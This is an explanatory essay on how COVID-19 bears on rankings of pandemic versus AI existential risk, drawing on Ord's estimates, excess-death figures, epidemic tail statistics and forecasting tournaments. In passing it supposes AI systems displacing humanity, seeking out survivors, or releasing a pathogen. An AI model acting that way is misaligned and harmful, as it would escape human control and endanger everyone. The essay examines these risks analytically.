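# How COVID-19 changed the comparison between pandemic risk and AI risk

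## How were pandemic risk and AI risk ranked before COVID-19?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, such as through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dystopia that never ends. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death short of extinction, with thresholds that range from 100,000 deaths to 10% of humanity, depending on the author. In the years before COVID-19, people who tried to rank such dangers mostly put advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics at the top, usually with AI first.

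Much of this ranking took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. They argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive now can affect whether they exist. If that is right, a disease that kills everybody is far more than ten times as bad as one that kills a tenth of humanity, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

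Longtermists focus on a narrow part of biological risk. They use "biosecurity" for work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, mainly the worst ones, and "catastrophic biorisk" for the risk of pandemics far worse than COVID-19. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a threshold for catastrophic biorisk in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), a profile for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. His rough threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, about the worst toll of any disaster on record. This excluded antibiotic resistance, even though one worst-case model has it killing 100 million people over 35 years. Lewis also thought COVID-19, then in its first months, was very unlikely to qualify. He admitted that the threshold was a guess and that others would set it higher or much lower.

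### Three tests for ranking causes

Effective altruists compare causes by importance (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little is spent on it) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Multiplying the three gives a very rough idea of how much good an extra dollar does.

Lewis counted about $3 billion of planned US government spending on biosecurity in 2019. Much of that money does little against the worst outbreaks, so he estimated the world's useful effort at roughly $1 billion a year. To assess tractability, he cited a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion on joint human and animal health measures would make pandemics 20% less likely, though he thought this was optimistic.

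80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) estimated total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines at "well under $10 million a year". Robert Wiblin, the charity's research director, guessed when funding was near $10 million that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. On these figures, a 1% cut in the risk costs around $10 million for AI and $95 million to $170 million for pandemics. This comparison illustrates the argument from neglectedness, but it is crude because the AI number is a guess and the World Bank's 20% applies to pandemics in general, most of which would fall far short of Lewis's marker.

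### Ord's estimates

The best-known ranking appeared in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020, six days before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Ord gave his own estimate of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He explained the numbers in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

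| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals are not ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
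| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord described these as "my own subjective estimates". He thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject and only call risks "serious", which could mean one in a million or one in ten. But he did not think his evidence would compel readers to accept his exact figures. In the book he says the numbers are of the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

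Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ by exactly a factor of three, so his margin of error is wide enough to make the two risks equal or even reverse their order. It is far too small to close the gap between engineered and natural pandemics, which is more than three hundredfold. The margin may itself be too narrow. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), posted by MichaelA, a writer with the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after a decade of thought.

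The quality of the evidence behind Ord's estimates varies widely from one risk to the next. For natural risks he has a statistical argument. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the odds of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 per century the odds rise to 37%, and at 1 in 10,000 to 82%, so the true rate is probably about that low. The argument applies less well to pandemics than to asteroids. Air travel spreads disease faster than anything our ancestors faced, while germ theory, antibiotics and a population spread over the whole planet reduce the risk. Ord could not say how these factors balance out, and he left natural pandemics in the same range as other natural risks.

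Some past pandemics killed a great many people, but none of them came close to causing human extinction. Ord estimated that the Black Death killed 5% to 14% of the world's population, the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed up to about 10%, and the 1918 flu killed about 5%.

The track record of natural pandemics is little help in estimating the risk from engineered ones. Ord pointed out that natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host is at most a by-product, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult would be trying to cause mass death. He put little of his 1 in 30 estimate on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, because he thought an escaped laboratory strain would still be too much like its wild relatives to kill everyone. He guessed that more of the risk over the century came from small groups who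 want everybody dead than from states. Such groups are much weaker than states, but as biotechnology gets cheaper, the pool of people that might contain one of them grows. Nobody had measured how large that pool would get or how far its members could go. Ord also said that, for safety, he had held back much of what he thought about the worst possibilities, which is sensible but makes his figure harder for outsiders to check.

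Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk is the product of two numbers. He gave a 50% chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century, which he said matched the typical view among AI researchers and the public, and a 20% chance that humans would then lose control of their future. Surveys supported the first number. For the second, he relied on an analogy (our intelligence put us in charge of the planet, so something more intelligent might displace us) and on researchers finding it very hard to align AI with human values. He added that the people who underrate the danger will be the ones who go ahead and build. He thought someone who said 2% would not be far from him and should act in much the same way.

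Ord's estimate for AI also covers futures in which AI systems keep humans around for their own purposes, because his definition of existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. To meet that definition, a pandemic has to kill almost everyone or wreck civilisation past recovery. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that a disease would have to reach people in remote places and on nuclear submarines. An AI with its own goals could seek those people out. Some of AI's lead over engineered pandemics therefore comes from the wider range of outcomes that count as an AI catastrophe.

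Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, asked whether the most unprecedented risks had the highest estimates. Ord said there was a strong connection, because precedents provide data, and the data mostly confirm that the rates are low. He added that the large, uncertain estimates are also the ones that a little new evidence could change the most.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) had already estimated the biological risk with three models, all of which gave figures far lower than Ord's 1 in 30. The highest was 0.014% per century, and Ord's figure is more than 200 times larger. That model takes a power law for the death tolls of bioterrorist attacks (a curve on which larger events get steadily rarer), extends it to five billion deaths, and assumes a 10% chance that such a toll ends in extinction. The models use conservative assumptions and ignore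 the spread of biotechnology, so they probably underestimate the risk, but a 200-fold difference is a lot to explain that way. Even so, the paper concluded that reducing the risk was very cost-effective, at between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, if future lives are counted. An informal 2008 survey of experts, which Lewis reproduced with a warning to weigh it lightly, had median estimates much closer to Ord's, at 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 and 0.05% for a natural one.

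Ord's total of 1 in 6 assumes that humanity responds to these risks. If the world carried on mostly ignoring them, he would have said about 1 in 3, twice as high. He expected near misses with both AI and biotechnology to make people take the risks more seriously. Such an event is called a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster that shows a larger one is possible and might prompt preparation.

### Two young fields

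Coefficient Giving, the largest longtermist funder, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In the mid-2010s, its staff reviewed global catastrophic risks and chose two priorities, biosecurity and AI.

Open Philanthropy has worked on biosecurity since 2015, starting with small grants. It recommended $300,000 in April 2015 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which pushes for better US policy, and another $1.3 million in August 2016. In January 2017 it made its first large grant in the field, giving $16 million to the Center for Health Security, a US think tank founded in 1998. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of little independent policy research on biosecurity and almost no recent work on global catastrophic biological risks. The Center for Health Security did not publish a first working definition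 of such risks until 2017.

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, set out the early case for focusing on AI risk in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The case relies partly on surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. 80,000 Hours estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020. That was at least five times the 2016 figure, but still a small fraction of what the US government alone was spending on biosecurity.

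Claire Zabel (2017), then on the staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, compared the two risks in a talk to effective altruists. She thought biological risks were the smaller threat to the far future. She also saw less upside in biosecurity, since well-made AI might do enormous good, while the best result in biosecurity is that nothing happens. She thought the danger in biology came more from people who mean harm, and she could imagine millions of people being able to do something quite destructive, whereas AI had a few capable laboratories.

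Her other contrasts favour biosecurity. Defenders can build countermeasures without the cooperation of whoever poses the threat. Progress depends more on gathering and analysing information than on pure insight. She also saw plenty of easy projects that nobody had taken up. On the three tests, AI ranked higher on importance, but there was a reasonable case for biosecurity on tractability.

Neglectedness was harder to judge, because biosecurity was a large, old field with billions in public money but did little work on the deadliest pandemics. Zabel said that until very recently, discussing events with more than a million deaths had been close to taboo there. Scarce funding had pushed researchers towards small outbreaks, which are more common and easier to justify studying to a sponsor, and many people had left the field.

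Like Ord, Zabel ranked deliberate attacks as the greatest danger, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. She put natural outbreaks last because of their record: no natural disease had brought humanity near collapse in recent times, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct. She conceded that deliberate attacks have hardly any record either. Her ranking rests on a forecast about technology, and she told her audience to treat all of it as preliminary.

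### What effective altruists thought in 2019

The wider effective altruism movement also ranked AI risk above pandemic risk. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people how much priority each cause should get. By average rating, AI risk came third, behind global poverty and research into which causes matter most, and biosecurity came fifth, just after climate change. AI risk was third again by share of "top priority" answers, behind global poverty and climate change, while biosecurity received about 4%.

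People who rated AI the top priority were also more likely to be longtermists. When they had to pick one broad cause, 85% of them chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who rated biosecurity the top priority. Nearly half of those who put biosecurity first therefore seem to have had other reasons for caring about biosecurity, such as preventing deaths from ordinary outbreaks.

Anyone could fill in the survey, so its results reflect a broad group more than the people who direct money. *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, an analysis of the same 2019 data, split the roughly 2,500 respondents by how involved they were. The more engaged half, representing perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people in the community, had priorities close to those of the movement's leaders. More engaged respondents also tended to rate AI higher. Members of LessWrong, a web forum where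 AI risk is a common topic, had 2.5 times the odds of making it their top priority, although Rethink Priorities warned that its models explained little of the variation between people.

In early 2020, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours also listed AI first and catastrophic biorisk second among the problems it wanted people to work on. That March, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported Ord's view that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat, and that engineered pandemics and out-of-control AI were still the likeliest causes of extinction. AI was already ranked ahead before COVID-19, but the gap in resources then grew while a pandemic was killing people all over the world, and that growth needs explaining.

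## What does COVID-19's death toll say about the chance of a pandemic that ends humanity?

Whether COVID-19 should have changed the ranking depends first on how close it came to the disasters that longtermists fear. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) between 2020 and 2023. The real toll was about three times as high. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for those four years, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. In 2021, the worst year, 10.4 million more people died than expected, an increase of almost 18%.

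Researchers prefer excess deaths because the reported count misses people who died without a test, and countries have different rules for recording a cause of death. Excess deaths also include people who died of something else because hospitals were full or they avoided going. Lockdowns lowered the total by preventing deaths from flu and road accidents, as WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains. The gap between the two measures widened as countries stopped testing. In 2020 there was nearly one additional death for every reported one, and by 2023 there were about nine.

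Other groups' totals differ by millions. For 2020 and 2021 alone, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, with a range of 13.2 to 16.6 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* has 15.9 million for the same two years. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* has 18.2 million, according to TIME. The Economist's running estimate, which comes from a machine-learning model, had reached 28.5 million by January 2024, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024).

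Most of the disagreement comes from missing records. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death counts for only 100 countries, including just six of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For most other countries, they predicted deaths from factors such as test results, income and lockdown strictness. For India, they had data from 17 of 36 states and territories, and their estimate of 4.7 million deaths could be off by well over a million in either direction.

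Even for countries with excellent records, estimates also depend on how many deaths the researchers would have expected in a normal year. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. Then they noticed that an adjustment to earlier years had made the expected number too low, and a better baseline cut the estimate by more than a third, to 122,000.

A round figure of 25 million, about midway between WHO's number and The Economist's, is good enough for what follows.

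### How deadly was an infection?

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die, counting undetected infections. Researchers estimate it by comparing deaths with the number of people whose blood contains antibodies to the virus. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) drew on more than 2,000 antibody surveys conducted before vaccines were available. The rate was lowest at age 7 and rose steeply after that.

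| Age | Infection fatality rate before vaccines | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0023% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 30 | 0.057% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 60 | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 90 | 20.3% | 1 in 5 |

A country's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how old its people are. In July 2020 the rate was 2.1% in Portugal and 1.75% in Japan, and it varied more than thirtyfold across 190 countries and territories. Age structure accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the 39 countries with the best data. The median country's rate fell from 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% at the start of 2021, probably because treatment improved.

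Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a lower median fatality rate of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after a correction for the type of antibody test. He divided counted COVID-19 deaths by infections, whereas the 2022 study used an estimate of all COVID-19 deaths, including unreported ones, which raises the rate. The 2022 study also corrected for tests that miss old infections, which adds infections and so lowers the rate. Some of the variation also reflects real differences between places. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data*, found that infected New Yorkers under 65 were more likely to die in spring 2020 than infected people of the same age in most of the other places they compared.

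Nobody serious disputes that the typical country's rate was well under 1%.

### From COVID-19 to 10% of humanity, and to everyone

A toll of 25 million is about 0.3% of 8 billion people. COVID-19 would have had to kill about three times as many people to reach 1% of humanity, or 80 million, and 32 times as many to reach Lewis's threshold of 10%, or 800 million. The uncertainty about the toll makes little difference here, because the 10% threshold is 36 times WHO's figure and 28 times The Economist's.

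A pandemic that infected 80% of the world would kill 1% of humanity if its fatality rate were 1.25%. COVID-19 was deadlier than this in Portugal and Japan, and a world as old as Japan might have lost 1% of its people to an uncontrolled COVID-19 pandemic. To kill 10% of humanity, the fatality rate would have to be 12.5%, which is 27 to 40 times COVID-19's rate in the median country in 2020. Such a disease would be as dangerous to a healthy 30-year-old as COVID-19 was to somebody in their eighties.

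Extinction would take far more deaths than the 10% threshold. If a disease infected 80% of people and killed them all, 1.6 billion would be left. If it infected 99% and killed 99% of those, about 160 million would survive. Ebola, at its worst, has killed around 90% of the people it infected, and a disease that deadly would leave 800 million alive even if it infected everyone. Estimates of the smallest population that could rebuild the species run to a few thousand. If the minimum is 7,000, extinction means killing more than 99.9999% of people. At that extreme the formula is not much use, since the outcome depends on whether the disease reaches islands, submarines and remote villages, and on whether the survivors can feed themselves.

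A permanent collapse of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe. It could happen with far fewer deaths than extinction, but nobody knows how many. COVID-19 doesn't help answer that, because it killed 0.3% of the population, most of them old, and nearly every institution survived.

### Does COVID-19 show that modern pandemics are survivable?

On an optimistic reading, the death toll shows that modern medicine and government can cope with pandemics, because a new virus spread across the world and 99.7% of humanity survived.

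Humanity would survive a pandemic if a few places could hold out against it, and COVID-19 provides some evidence that they could. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* lists seven countries and territories, including New Zealand, Iceland, Taiwan and Japan, where fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 combined than past trends predicted. China's measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may also have cut cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

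Humanity survived COVID-19 mainly because the virus rarely killed the people it infected. At the median fatality rate of April 2020, a virus that infected 80% of humanity would have killed about 30 million people, or 0.37% of the world's population. That is not far above the number who died. The calculation is crude because it ignores overwhelmed hospitals and later, more lethal variants such as Delta. But it suggests that humanity would have survived even with a fairly incompetent response. We can therefore learn little from the pandemic about how we would cope with a disease that killed one in eight.

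COVID-19's death toll is only weak evidence that modern pandemics are survivable, because it was almost as likely on a pessimist's view as on an optimist's. An optimist who thinks that one pandemic in 10,000 would end civilisation would have given civilisation a 99.99% chance of surviving the next one. A pessimist who thinks that one in 100 would end it would have given it a 99% chance. Somebody who thought before COVID-19 that the two were equally likely to be right should now favour the optimist by 50.2% to 49.8%. Even if the pessimist had thought that one pandemic in ten would end civilisation, that person would only move to about 53% in favour of the optimist.

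### One draw from a heavy-tailed distribution

On a more pessimistic reading, COVID-19 is one draw from a distribution in which a few enormous epidemics cause most of the deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with about 137.5 million deaths, accounts for nearly 40% of the total. Nine in ten killed fewer than 6.5 million, so a toll of 22 million puts COVID-19 among the largest on record, at least before adjusting for population.

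Cirillo and Taleb argue that the tolls follow a power law. Among epidemics that kill more than some minimum number of people u, the chance that one kills more than x people is (u/x)^α. The exponent α controls how quickly larger epidemics become rare. An epidemic ten times as large is a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a third as likely if α is 0.5. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, because occasional epidemics are large enough to keep raising the average of the tolls observed so far.

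Cirillo and Taleb estimated 1/α at 1.62, so α is about 0.6. Because no disease can kill more than the world's 7.7 billion people, they rescaled the data so that the toll could approach that number but never pass it, fitted the curve, and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. The historical average understates the expected damage because the worst events that the distribution allows mostly have not happened yet. They concluded that pandemics carry a "potentially existential risk". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, repeats the conclusion and adds that forecasting a single number for such a variable makes no sense.

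The estimate of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, so the true value could be below 1, which would mean a finite average. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them just as well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. Very large events are much more common than they would be if the toll itself followed a bell curve, but they become rare faster than under a power law. Corral simulated log-normal epidemics, ran Cirillo and Taleb's two main tests on them, and could not distinguish the results from those for the real epidemics. He also showed that the record has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, so most of the others from that period must be missing.

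The choice of curve matters enormously for the risk of extinction. Corral fitted both to the better-documented years from 1485 to 2000, which contain 50 epidemics, or about ten per century. He did not extrapolate his curves to the whole human population, but the arithmetic is easy to do from his parameters:

| Toll | Epidemics per century above this toll, power law | Epidemics per century above this toll, log-normal |
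|---|---|---|
| 25 million (0.3% of 8 billion) | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 80 million (1%) | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 800 million (10%) | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.10 | 0.0009 |

The curves differ by a factor of about two for a pandemic of COVID-19's size, 16 for one that kills 10% of humanity, and more than 100 for one that kills everyone. We should not take the bottom row literally, because neither curve has an upper limit and the largest toll in those 515 years was 59 million. But the two curves fit the data equally well and still differ this much, so we cannot determine the risk of extinction from the data.

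Adding COVID-19 to the data barely changes the power-law estimate. Corral's exponent for 1485 to 2000 is 0.325, with a standard error of about 0.05. Including COVID-19, with 22.1 million deaths, lowers the exponent to 0.314, a drop of about a fifth of a standard error. The modelled chance that any given epidemic kills 800 million people rises from 2.2% to 2.4%. A statistician who believes in the power law should therefore have become very slightly more worried after COVID-19, because it was a big event by historical standards.

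I think this reading is better than the optimistic one, though it has limits. It predicts that most pandemics will be moderate and that a rare one will be dreadful. COVID-19 easily fits that prediction, but almost any other death toll would too.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival rule out

Ord's argument from humanity's long survival provides a check on the extrapolation. If natural pandemics had a 10% chance of killing everyone each century, as the power law in the table implies, the odds of surviving 2,000 centuries would be less than 1 in 10^90. That curve must therefore bend downwards before it reaches the whole population. At the log-normal rate of 0.09% per century, we would have had about a 17% chance of surviving this long, so our survival would not be surprising.

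In *The Precipice*, Ord says that an extinction risk from natural causes above 0.1% per century is incompatible with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. Human survival by itself gives a slightly weaker bound. At a risk of 0.1% per century, our chance of lasting this long would be about 13%, and it only drops to 5% when the risk reaches 0.15%. The 0.1% bound therefore depends partly on the record of other species. That record also helps because we can observe the extinction of other mammals, whereas we were always going to find that our own ancestors survived. The only confirmed mammal extinction caused by disease is that of a rat species on Christmas Island.

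COVID-19 adds essentially nothing to 2,000 centuries of evidence. The more serious question, which Ord could not settle, is whether the bound from that evidence still applies to modern life. But he notes that if the old risk was below 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have had to grow twentyfold to reach 1%, which he finds unlikely. He puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and thinks most of that is the risk of a collapse with no recovery.

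Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks effective altruists overestimate these dangers, argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that Ord gives no support for even that number. Ord himself notes that the Black Death killed a quarter to a half of the people in affected regions, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. Thorstad asks why, given this, anyone should believe the chance of permanent collapse is as high as 1 in 10,000, since probabilities can be far smaller. He doubts that anyone believes 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe.

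A reader replied that we should re-run the emergence of a natural pandemic instead of COVID-19, which everybody agrees killed far fewer than 5% of those it infected, and count how many of the 10,000 re-runs have a fatality rate above 50% or above 90%. The reader is right, but 10,000 re-runs is also too few. Ord's estimate is for a century, and at Corral's rate of ten sizeable epidemics per century, it comes to one existential catastrophe in about 100,000 epidemics, which does not sound so high to me.

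Still, nobody knows what the count would be. Ord and Thorstad disagree mostly about where to start when evidence runs out. Ord starts from the upper bound and goes some way below it. Thorstad starts by assuming that most things have a negligible chance of ending civilisation, and wants a positive argument before he raises his estimate. Their disagreement makes little difference to the total biological risk in Ord's table, because he puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and nearly all of the total comes from engineered ones.

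### Can a natural pandemic tell us about an engineered one?

On a third reading, COVID-19's toll is nearly irrelevant to the largest part of the risk. As Ord argued, a germ made on purpose need not resemble what evolution produces, so neither the 72 epidemics nor the 2,000 centuries tell us much about it. If this is right, somebody who accepted Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics in early 2020 should have had about the same estimate after counting the dead. (The reading assumes that COVID-19 had a natural origin. If it came from a laboratory accident, that would be evidence about how often accidents happen, though not about how bad they can get.)

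This cuts both ways. If natural pandemics can't reassure us about engineered ones, they can't frighten us about them either, and the case for 1 in 30 has to come from somewhere else. Sceptics think there is nowhere else. They split extinction by an engineered pandemic into steps:

1. A germ that could kill practically everyone has to be biologically possible.
2. People have to become able to make it this century.
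3. Somebody has to want to, and has to succeed.
4. Public health measures have to fail in every country.
5. Medicine has to fail as well.

They find each step doubtful. The deadliest known diseases leave survivors, and a disease that killed nearly everyone quickly would be easier to spot and isolate. Very few groups want to kill everyone, and a state would have no use for a weapon that also kills its own people. The fourth step looks weaker after COVID-19, since several countries, most of them islands, kept the virus out, or nearly so, for two years. As biology advances, the people working on cures also get better tools, and they far outnumber would-be mass murderers.

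Splitting an event into steps has its own pitfalls, though. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, the product is 1 in 32, almost exactly Ord's figure. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 1 in 3,000. Both 50% and 20% sound moderate for a single step. The steps are also connected, because if people could make such a germ, the available defences might well be inadequate. Multiplying the chances as if they were independent then makes the total too low. The steps also lead only to extinction, while Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse. The difference is probably modest, because Ord is fairly optimistic that civilisation would recover from a collapse, but it could be large for somebody less optimistic.

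Sceptics respond to the point about collapse by noting that invasion and disease killed up to 90% of the people in parts of Mesoamerica in the sixteenth century, and civilisation there continued, under terrible conditions. I don't find this entirely reassuring, because survivors of a global catastrophe would have no intact outside world to trade with or learn from, as Mesoamerica did. But it does suggest that the death toll needed to cause permanent collapse is far above Lewis's threshold of 10% of humanity.

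Thorstad argues that Ord's chapter on pandemics lacks the evidence to support its estimate of 1 in 30 and gives familiar facts that both sides accept. Laboratories do have accidents, but an escaped strain on the scale of the 1918 flu would not come close to ending civilisation. The US government commissioned a report of about a thousand pages on the risks of gain-of-function research, and the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, or 1% of humanity. The Soviet Union employed some 9,000 scientists on biological weapons in more than a dozen secret laboratories, but according to an expert whom Thorstad quotes, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Ord uses as his example of people who want everyone dead, killed 22 people with chemical weapons and failed with a biological one. Thorstad denies that the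 cult wanted to destroy humanity.

These facts are good evidence that mass killing with disease has been difficult so far, for states as well as small groups, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Thorstad had dismissed the danger from amateur biology partly because studies find little empirical support for the alarm. A reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that there obviously can't be empirical support for that yet. This seems correct to me, but it is an uncomfortable argument for defenders of the 1 in 30 figure. It means that their estimate rests almost entirely on a forecast about technology, and that a pandemic which killed 25 million people could neither confirm nor refute it.

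## Did experts and forecasters change their estimates of catastrophic pandemic risk after COVID-19?

Nobody asked the same people the same question about catastrophic pandemics before and after COVID-19, so there is no direct measure of how much it changed expert opinion. The existing estimates come from different people and cover different disasters over different periods. Williams's post *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects most of the estimates for human extinction or something close to it.

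The oldest estimate is the 2% median for engineered pandemics from the informal survey Sandberg and Bostrom ran in 2008. Pamlin and Armstrong published theirs in 2015, for what they called an "infinite impact", roughly extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised. The last two rows concern much smaller disasters. They come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

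| Date | Who made the estimate | Biological risk | Outcome | AI risk, same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 2.05% | Extinction by 2100 | 5% |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.01% | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | – |
| 2020 | Ord, *The Precipice* | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% |
| 2021 | Metaculus | 0.17% | Population falls by over 95% by 2100 | – |
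| 2022 | Tournament, superforecasters | 0.012% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Tournament, experts in each field | 1.01% | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% |
| 2025 | Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.3% a year | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | – |
| 2025–26 | Parry and colleagues, experts and superforecasters | 0.3%, then 0.2% | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | – |

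Estimates made before COVID-19 already ranged from 0.01% to 3.3%, a factor of 330, and the 2021 and 2022 estimates all fall inside that range. The pandemic could have doubled or halved everybody's estimate and the table would not show it. There is also no sign of a sharp rise, since none of the later figures for extinction is above the one from 2008. Definitions explain some of the differences. Ord's figure is higher partly because he includes permanent collapse and allows 20 more years. But the Metaculus figure is 12 times lower than the 2008 survey's, even though a 95% fall in population is easier to reach than extinction.

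### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. Its 169 forecasters were 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, compared reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, the organisers rewarded people on the long-run questions for predicting the other forecasters' answers, as Rose Hadshar explains in a companion post on the AI results.

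The organisers asked about extinction and catastrophe from disease only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they worried that a written debate would spread dangerous ideas. Respondents did not have to give reasons for their answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The figures for pathogens below come from the second survey, which only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed.

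| Median forecast, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | – |

The experts and forecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but their estimates of the chance that an engineered one kills everybody differed by a factor of a hundred. Although the experts know the subject, there were only seven of them, so one or two people could have moved their median a long way.

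The biorisk experts were also an unusual group. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Williams expects the biorisk experts to be more worried than attendees of an ordinary global health conference. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on short-run questions, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

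Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when asked how many biological weapons attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, the median expert answered zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. The superforecasters, who were less worried about the worst outcomes, expected 0.19 such attacks. The later deadline in the first question can explain part of the gap, and a median of zero doesn't rule out a worried minority. Williams also suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

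During the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Both groups cut their estimates for natural pathogens about tenfold. Dropout doesn't explain these changes, because they also appear among those who completed both surveys. The tenfold shifts took place within a few months, during which no new pandemic began, and any effect of COVID-19 on such estimates could easily be smaller.

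Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

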